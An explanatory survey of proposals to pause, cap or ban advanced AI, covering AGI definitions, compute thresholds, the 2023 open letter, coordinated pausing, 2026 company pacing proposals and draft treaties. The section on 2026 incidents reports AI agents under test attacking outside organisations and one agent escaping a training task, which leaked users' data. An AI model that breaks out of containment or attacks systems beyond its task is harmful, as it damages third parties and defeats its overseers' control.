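# Proposals to pause or ban advanced AI, and whether any of them bans AGI outright

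## Pauses, compute caps and bans: the terms and four questions

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, AI companies and legislators have proposed restrictions on developing the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would pause work for a few months, while others would cap the computing power that anyone may use or ban a kind of system altogether. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which developers hope to build. AGI is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, and ASI is AI that substantially exceeds it across most or all of them. "Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

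### Where people draw the line for AGI

People define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kolt 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al. 2025) defines it by cognitive ability instead, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper proposes giving AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on about a century of test results.

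By this second standard, AGI had not arrived in 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and the systems tested were strong on knowledge but weak on storing long-term memories. The same paper points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not settle whether a system that performs well only when a person prompts it would count. OpenAI's definition requires autonomy, so a very capable system that never acts on its own initiative could be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but not for OpenAI. Other scholars think the question is already settled. Kolt cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, whose title says the evidence is clear on whether AI already has human-level intelligence.

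Superintelligence is no better defined. Kolt defines it as AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities", which is nearly the same as OpenAI's description of AGI. So the title of a proposed ban is a poor guide to what it covers. The definitions clause matters more, though writing such a clause into law is hard.

### How developers train a model, and what FLOP measures

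An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Developers run huge amounts of data through the model while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. This first stage, called pre-training, takes months for the most advanced models. In the next stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it follow instructions or work through problems in steps.

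A computer trains a model by doing arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole training run is the model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰. A thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵, and in practice longer, because chips do not sustain their top speed. The speed of a chip or a data centre is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A law can limit either the total or the speed.

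Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model. The usual figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates them from chip counts, training time, and the size of the model and its data. When those aren't available, Epoch uses test scores. The table gives some of its estimates, with each model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

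| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

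Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for a little over three months. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. These numbers are based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

"Largest known" may also not mean largest, because the institute's table has no compute figure for leading closed models of 2026 such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An informal estimate on the LessWrong forum page for *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate is based on a guess at the electricity and chips available to the company, so it shows only the likely scale.

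Even the better estimates can be off by a wide margin, so outsiders can rely on little more than the order of magnitude. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It inferred the figure from benchmark scores, and when it tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below that of Grok 4, which would suggest a run several times larger than the earlier estimate.

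Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. The first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

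### Why compute became the handle for regulation

Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data. Models that predict better tend to have wider abilities, and with them more ways to do harm. This gives regulators a reason to care about compute, but its practical advantages probably matter as much. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation takes little work, and that the companies renting out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. A high compute threshold also spares small firms, since only rich ones can afford training runs that large.

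The European Union and the United States have both set rules based on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule made it illegal to train a model above the threshold, as long as the developer met these duties.

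Scholars who defend compute thresholds want regulators to use them as a first filter for deciding where to look. Heim and Koessler recommend this use, and they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions. A compute cap does just that, because it makes a run lawful or unlawful based on one number. Someone who wants a cap can fairly cite this work to show that compute is measurable and checkable, but not to show that compute alone should determine whether a run is lawful. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures triggered by compute, so long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary, which is closer to a temporary cap than to a permanent one.

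A compute limit must also specify which compute counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, while a recital of the EU AI Act counts all training before release. The case for counting only pre-training has weakened since about September 2024, when developers began to use post-training compute much more effectively. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Such gains make any fixed limit less effective over time. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores 20 points higher on the institute's index.

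### Five kinds of restriction

In public debate, people use the terms for stopping AI more loosely than they need to. The rules in the right-hand column are invented examples that show each kind in its simplest form.

| Term | Meaning | A rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A halt to a stated kind of development that is meant to end, at a date or on a condition | The leading laboratories agree to start no new frontier training run for six months. |
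| Moratorium | A pause imposed by law or treaty | A statute suspends new frontier training runs for two years. |
| Compute cap | A legal upper limit on the computing power used to train or run an AI system | No one may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. |
| Conditional prohibition | A ban that stands until stated conditions are met | No one may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do so safely. |
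| Full AGI ban | A prohibition on developing AGI, named as such, at any level of computing power and with no set end | No one may develop AGI, on any computer, and this law does not expire. |

Real proposals mix these. A moratorium can use a compute threshold to define which training runs it suspends, and a cap can be temporary. Some writers also use "moratorium" for a ban with no end date. The subtlest distinction is between a pause that ends when a condition is met and a conditional prohibition, which differ in what people expect to happen. Those who call for a pause assume that work will resume and want time to prepare. Under a conditional prohibition, the ban is the normal state, and whoever wants to build the system has to make the case for lifting it.

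A ban on superintelligence can leave AGI lawful. Suppose a country forbids the development of any AI that substantially exceeds the best human experts across most cognitive tasks. A company then builds a system that passes every test in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery at the level of a well-educated adult. It can keep accounts, write software and draft contracts about as well as a competent employee, but no better than the best people in any of those jobs. The system is AGI by their definition, and the company has broken no law. A million copies of it working together might count as the forbidden superintelligence, depending on how the law is drafted. Kolt reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pictures superintelligence in a similar way, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of many models working together. If the law used Kolt's own definition of superintelligence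 instead, the ban would also cover what OpenAI calls AGI.

A compute cap, by contrast, can block AGI without mentioning it. For example, a treaty might limit every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than any of the five models in the table of training runs used. If AGI takes more compute than those models did, nobody could lawfully build it, and the drafters would not have to argue over how to define it. But if someone found a way to reach AGI with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would permit it.

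A cap also applies to large training runs whatever their purpose. But when Epoch AI looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing, it found none, so a cap at that level would have affected only language models and a few video generators.

### Four questions for every proposal

Because the labels are unreliable, it is better to compare proposals by their terms. Four questions bring out most of what matters.

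1. What does the proposal forbid? The object may be a capability, an amount of compute or a kind of research, such as work on AI systems that improve themselves. A limit on compute applies before training begins. For a capability, the developer may learn that the system is over the line only after building it. Research is harder still to pin down, since some of it needs few chips or none.

2. Does it cover development, or only deployment? A rule against deployment keeps a system off the market and leaves it in the hands of the company that trained it, which may go on using it internally. "Development" needs some care as well. The final training run is only part of the work: Epoch AI, drawing on press projections, put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, against roughly half a billion for a run the size of Grok 4's. A rule that covers final runs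 alone would leave most of that experimentation untouched.

3. When does the restriction end? It may end on a date, on a condition or not at all. If there is a condition, a good deal turns on who judges whether anyone has met it.

4. Who detects a breach, and who punishes it? A promise between companies may have no enforcer except public opinion. A statute has courts behind it but stops at the border, while a treaty needs some way for governments to check on one another. Size matters here too. A run that uses 310 gigawatt-hours, about what 31 average wind turbines produce in a year, is hard to hide, and one with a hundredth of the compute is much less so.

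A proposal counts as a full AGI ban only if it forbids developing AGI as such, at any level of compute, with no set end. A compute cap doesn't qualify, however low, because training runs below it stay legal even if they produce AGI. A permanent ban on superintelligence doesn't qualify either, unless it defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AGI. A ban on AGI that lifts once its developers can prove the system safe is a conditional prohibition, even though a condition that nobody knows how to meet could keep it in force for as long as a full ban.

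## Voluntary pauses by developers, from the 2023 open letter to the 2026 pacing proposals

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

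More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared, independently audited safety protocols, which would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on weaker systems could continue, and the signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

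The letter did not specify how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4," and because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, a rival could not have known whether its next training run would exceed the limit. The signatories also did not name anyone to verify the pause. In April, the institute followed up with a policy brief recommending third-party audits and regulation of access to computing power, but governments would have needed far longer than six months to set these up.

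No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk had already incorporated xAI, which went on to carry out the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, within two months of the open letter, OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. It also thought the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and audit any project above some threshold of capability or compute. OpenAI gave no figure for the rate or the threshold. Its 2026 proposals contain less about inspection than this one.

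### The case against a pause, and the replies

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence to do the most good, hosted a debate on whether a pause would help. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make things worse.

One of her reasons was that computing power would keep accumulating. Suppose chip supply keeps up with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute during a pause, and developers then restart with the largest run the chips allow. The first new run would be about 2.2 times as large as the last one before the pause if the pause lasted six months, and 25 times as large if it lasted two years. Developers would then skip several generations of models, each of which would have given them a chance to notice problems while they were small.

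The strength of this objection depends on why companies buy chips. A firm that may not train larger models for two years has less reason to order more hardware, unless it can use the hardware to run its existing models. Regulators could also require developers to restart with training runs of a fixed size and increase it gradually. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause that ends all at once than against one with a gradual restart. But training methods would also improve during the pause, and a limit on the size of the first run would not offset those improvements.

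Belrose also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, so that the work would move to less careful developers. The letter's signatories had asked for all key actors to take part, which would meet the objection only if they all did. David Manheim gave a fuller answer in *What's in a Pause?*, where he proposed a standing international regime, built up over time, to restrict dangerous systems. He was skeptical of a sudden stop. His reply is sensible, but it gives up on companies pausing voluntarily, and Belrose's objection still holds against a pause by a handful of firms acting alone.

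Quintin Pope and Matthew Barnett both worried about concentrated power. Pope warned that restrictions on training would tend to leave the technology with a few large companies or governments. Barnett was more concerned about an indefinite pause. He thought enforcing one would require a worldwide authority with sweeping powers, because breaking the rules takes fewer resources as chips and methods improve. Jeffrey Heninger disagreed in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, pointing out that heavy regulation has stopped progress in particular industries while the rest of society carried on as usual. Civil nuclear power in several countries is one example. But training a given AI system gets cheaper and easier to hide every year, unlike building a reactor, so Heninger's precedents are more reassuring about the first years of a pause than about later ones.

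Belrose argued that researchers learn to align AI systems, or make them behave as people intend, by experimenting on the newest models, which a pause would prevent. The blogger Scott Alexander, summing up the debate, described a "surgical pause" meant to address this objection. Developers would pause only when models were capable enough for researchers to learn something useful about alignment from them, but not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. It is hard to know when that moment has come, though in 2026 the head of Anthropic announced that it had.

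### Coordinated pausing

A pause can also begin with a discovery. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
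3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it has met certain safety thresholds.

Under one proposed scheme, a company that found, for example, that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus would stop work on the model and tell its competitors, who would stop work on similar models before those gained the same ability. All the companies would then work on safeguards, and none would lose ground by having been honest. The open letter's signatories had asked companies to stop for six months whatever their models could do. Under this scheme, companies would stop only when a model showed a dangerous ability, which might never happen or might happen three times in a year.

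Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. In the first and weakest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They found the idea promising but saw serious legal obstacles, above all antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The scheme also relies on the tests detecting dangerous capabilities. In the voluntary versions, the company that finds such a capability has the most to lose by reporting it.

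Companies each adopted part of this scheme separately. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", written with help from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Other developers followed with similar documents. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the elements they share include commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Such a promise covers the first two steps of the scheme but doesn't require the company to notify competitors or require them to join the halt, so a company that keeps its promise bears the competitive disadvantage alone.

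In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate from the third edition of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that is level with its rivals is presumably under the most pressure to cut corners, so the revised policy removes the promise where it was most useful. The change illustrates why Alaga and Schuett wanted all developers to pause together.

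### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. During the testing, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

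OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training task and reached a public chatbot service, which leaked users' images as a result, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of November, TechCrunch was still asking the company whether that pause had ended.

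These were real pauses that set OpenAI back, and they show that a frontier developer can stop work at short notice. As in the individual policies, a company stopped its own work after an accident of its own while its competitors carried on. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same week that OpenAI announced the September pause. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later complained in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

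### Pacing instead of pausing

By September, some employees of the companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on governments to control the speed of frontier development. Its main concern was AI that automates AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found empirical support for the claim that full automation of this research is approaching fast, but did not accept all of the letter's claims.

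Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the same slogan. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The 2023 letter "made little sense", he wrote, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and studying them for this purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, the models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His proposal closely resembles Alexander's surgical pause, with the large difference that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical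 progress".

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access its employees have, to check whether the company followed its own safety practices during training as well as at release. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

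Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators are the most concrete part of the plan. They fill a gap in the 2023 letter because, working inside the company, they can see whether a training run has started, though they can't order it to stop. The limits on the rate of progress were much less developed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, later admitted that the company was "still working on if or how they can be converted into policy language", as *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* records.

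The essay drew more support from companies than from governments. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Musk, however, doubted that research itself would slow, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports, but he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would limit only deployment.

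### Perplexity as a measure of capability

An agreement to limit the rate of progress needs a way to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, researchers look up the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that it gave to the tokens that did come next, and take the average of their negative logarithms:

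log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 the first time, 0.25 the second and 0.8 the third. Its log-perplexity, the average of the negative natural logs of these probabilities, is about 0.77. Its perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each time between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

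Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal computer code. The table's perplexity column is calculated from those scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
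| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Between 0.76 and 0.70, the probability that a model typically gives to the right token rises only from about 47% to 50%, but Pachocki points out that abilities nobody predicted have appeared along the way. He thinks AI could produce a burst of new pre-training methods as early as 2027, too fast for alignment work to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of trouble.

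A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because perplexity reflects gains from more efficient training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes this argument from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was commenting in a personal capacity. The limit would also be simple to apply inside a company because developers can measure a model's perplexity during pre-training and stop the run when it nears the limit.

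Perplexity does not capture many gains in capability. Pachocki himself notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. According to the same commentary, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's models improved enormously over that time, mostly through post-training. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, developers could have kept the agreement and still built most of what they built by late 2025. A perplexity limit would need a second limit for capabilities that come from post-training, which would have to be based on Pachocki's "other measurements."

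Two equally good models from different companies can also get different scores, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways and longer tokens are harder to guess. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has proposed calculating scores per byte of text instead of per token. Microsoft has also shown that models can be compared when the test data and the way of dividing text are the same. With OpenAI's permission, it used OpenAI's versions of both and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't check scores on code they aren't allowed to see. Publishing the test data would let them check, but developers could then train on it.

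The choice of data also matters. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. By the same logic, a company could build a model that is brilliant at biology but mediocre at code, and it would stay above such a limit. No one knows how low the score can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller and smaller improvements in the score to mean larger and larger gains in intelligence. Regulators would then have to set the limit very precisely at the stage where an error would do the most harm. Pachocki proposed neither a first figure nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

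### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In the OpenAI post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman made perplexity part of a broader proposal. They want the industry to adopt two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow". The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", would help define the thresholds. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models.

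The second principle is a pause that starts when a threshold is reached and ends when a condition is met, much like the last steps of coordinated pausing. The first is more unusual for an AI company. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to lift the limit. Every other company proposal treats safety work as the way to earn permission to continue.

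The post sets no numerical ceiling and no penalty for exceeding one, and it doesn't name anyone who would check. InfoCom remarks that it also leaves the role of governments open. Perplexity does not supply a ceiling, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how the model compares with a person. To apply the first principle, someone would have to decide how much smarter than people a system at 0.65 is, and there is no accepted way to do that. In a message on X that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

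### Anthropic's proposals for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a few hours earlier the same day, Amodei (2026) offered Congress an outline for a law on frontier AI. Anthropic had been asking for legislation since the summer. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

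By October the company had drafted a narrow bill. It would let the government act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*. Even then, only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a federal court in Washington. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act.

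The November outline goes further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out its five rules:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
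- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block the training or operation of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The last two rules would slow development itself. The waiting period is the only restriction in any of the 2026 proposals that comes with a number, and it is modest. During the wait, a company could presumably keep using its previous model for the same research, so the rule would delay each round of development but not stop the cycle. The fifth rule could in principle stop a training run for years, depending on where the limits are and who sets them. Amodei's "early outline" does not settle either question. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests to perplexity without naming a concrete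 measure of its own.

On enforcement, though, Amodei goes much further than Altman and Brockman. He wants a law with compulsory tests and the power to block a model. He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), otherwise a severe critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

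Anthropic has begun to apply some of these proposals to itself. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing six weeks as a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that he will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, about a fifth of the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

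Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts, and that the company decides for itself when the work is good enough. The piece accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", and it released two new models on 9 November. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them report on them, which would burden the company very little. The 14-day rule would be harder to check, because it exempts safety research, and the same experiment can often serve both safety research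 and the work the rule restricts.

### Whether any of them would give up AGI

The signatories of the 2023 open letter requested a six-month pause, followed by better-supervised development, although they also asked whether humanity should develop minds that might replace it and wrote that powerful AI should wait until people are confident that its effects will be good. Alaga and Schuett assume throughout their paper that developers will resume work after a pause. In 2026 the companies still describe AGI as their goal. Suleyman, welcoming OpenAI's figures, wrote that everyone in the field had joined it to build safe AGI.

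In the last paragraph of its post, OpenAI comes closer than any other company to renouncing a kind of AI. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control", and they invite every other frontier laboratory to promise the same. The promise covers only superintelligence, so developers could still build AGI, and it commits OpenAI to nothing as long as the company believes that it can keep control.

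Amodei rejects a halt more openly, writing that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this goes further than OpenAI's promise, since it covers all AI development. But Anthropic would be the judge of its own beliefs, and nobody could hold it to the promise. It would also be stopping alone, in a race that its leader says it must not let others win. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, replied the same evening that "laws are better" than blog posts.

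## The 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which would make governments responsible for stopping dangerous AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) offered the treaty's fourteen articles as a template for world leaders. Miotti worked at ControlAI, through which he later campaigned against superintelligence.

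The draft treaty's main provision is a cap on training compute. One paragraph of Article II also commits states to ban AGI itself, however little compute it takes. None of the voluntary proposals includes such a ban.

### The two proposals behind it

A month earlier, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed that one international laboratory be the only place where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Outside the laboratory, a moratorium would apply to training runs above a set size, for which they suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. They also proposed a lower "Frontier Threshold", above which national authorities would monitor and audit developers.

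Member states would order cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to refuse runs above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud providers already track the size of the runs they host. This approach is less useful for a developer that owns its data centres, as xAI does. For the longer term, they also proposed a chip directory and export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

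Scientists at MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only after succeeding, and if the proof failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would undergo strict background checks and work cut off from the internet, and they could go to prison for leaking. Singapore was one suggested site. The three authors described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", and they left open how states would enforce the moratorium and whether states would ever agree to it.

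The other forerunner is Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), also from 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that it would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also research alignment. An international commission would oversee the treaty, which would unconditionally prohibit development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That ceiling is only about a fifth higher than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so even the joint laboratory could barely have gone beyond the best public model of the day.

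An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for much the same measures: compute thresholds that fall over time, a shared laboratory and a compliance commission. It also called for public access to models within safe limits, which its signatories hoped would give countries less reason to race.

| Scheme | Extra rules above (FLOP) | Only an international laboratory above | Nobody above |
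|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Frontier Threshold, no figure | 10²⁴ | No such limit |
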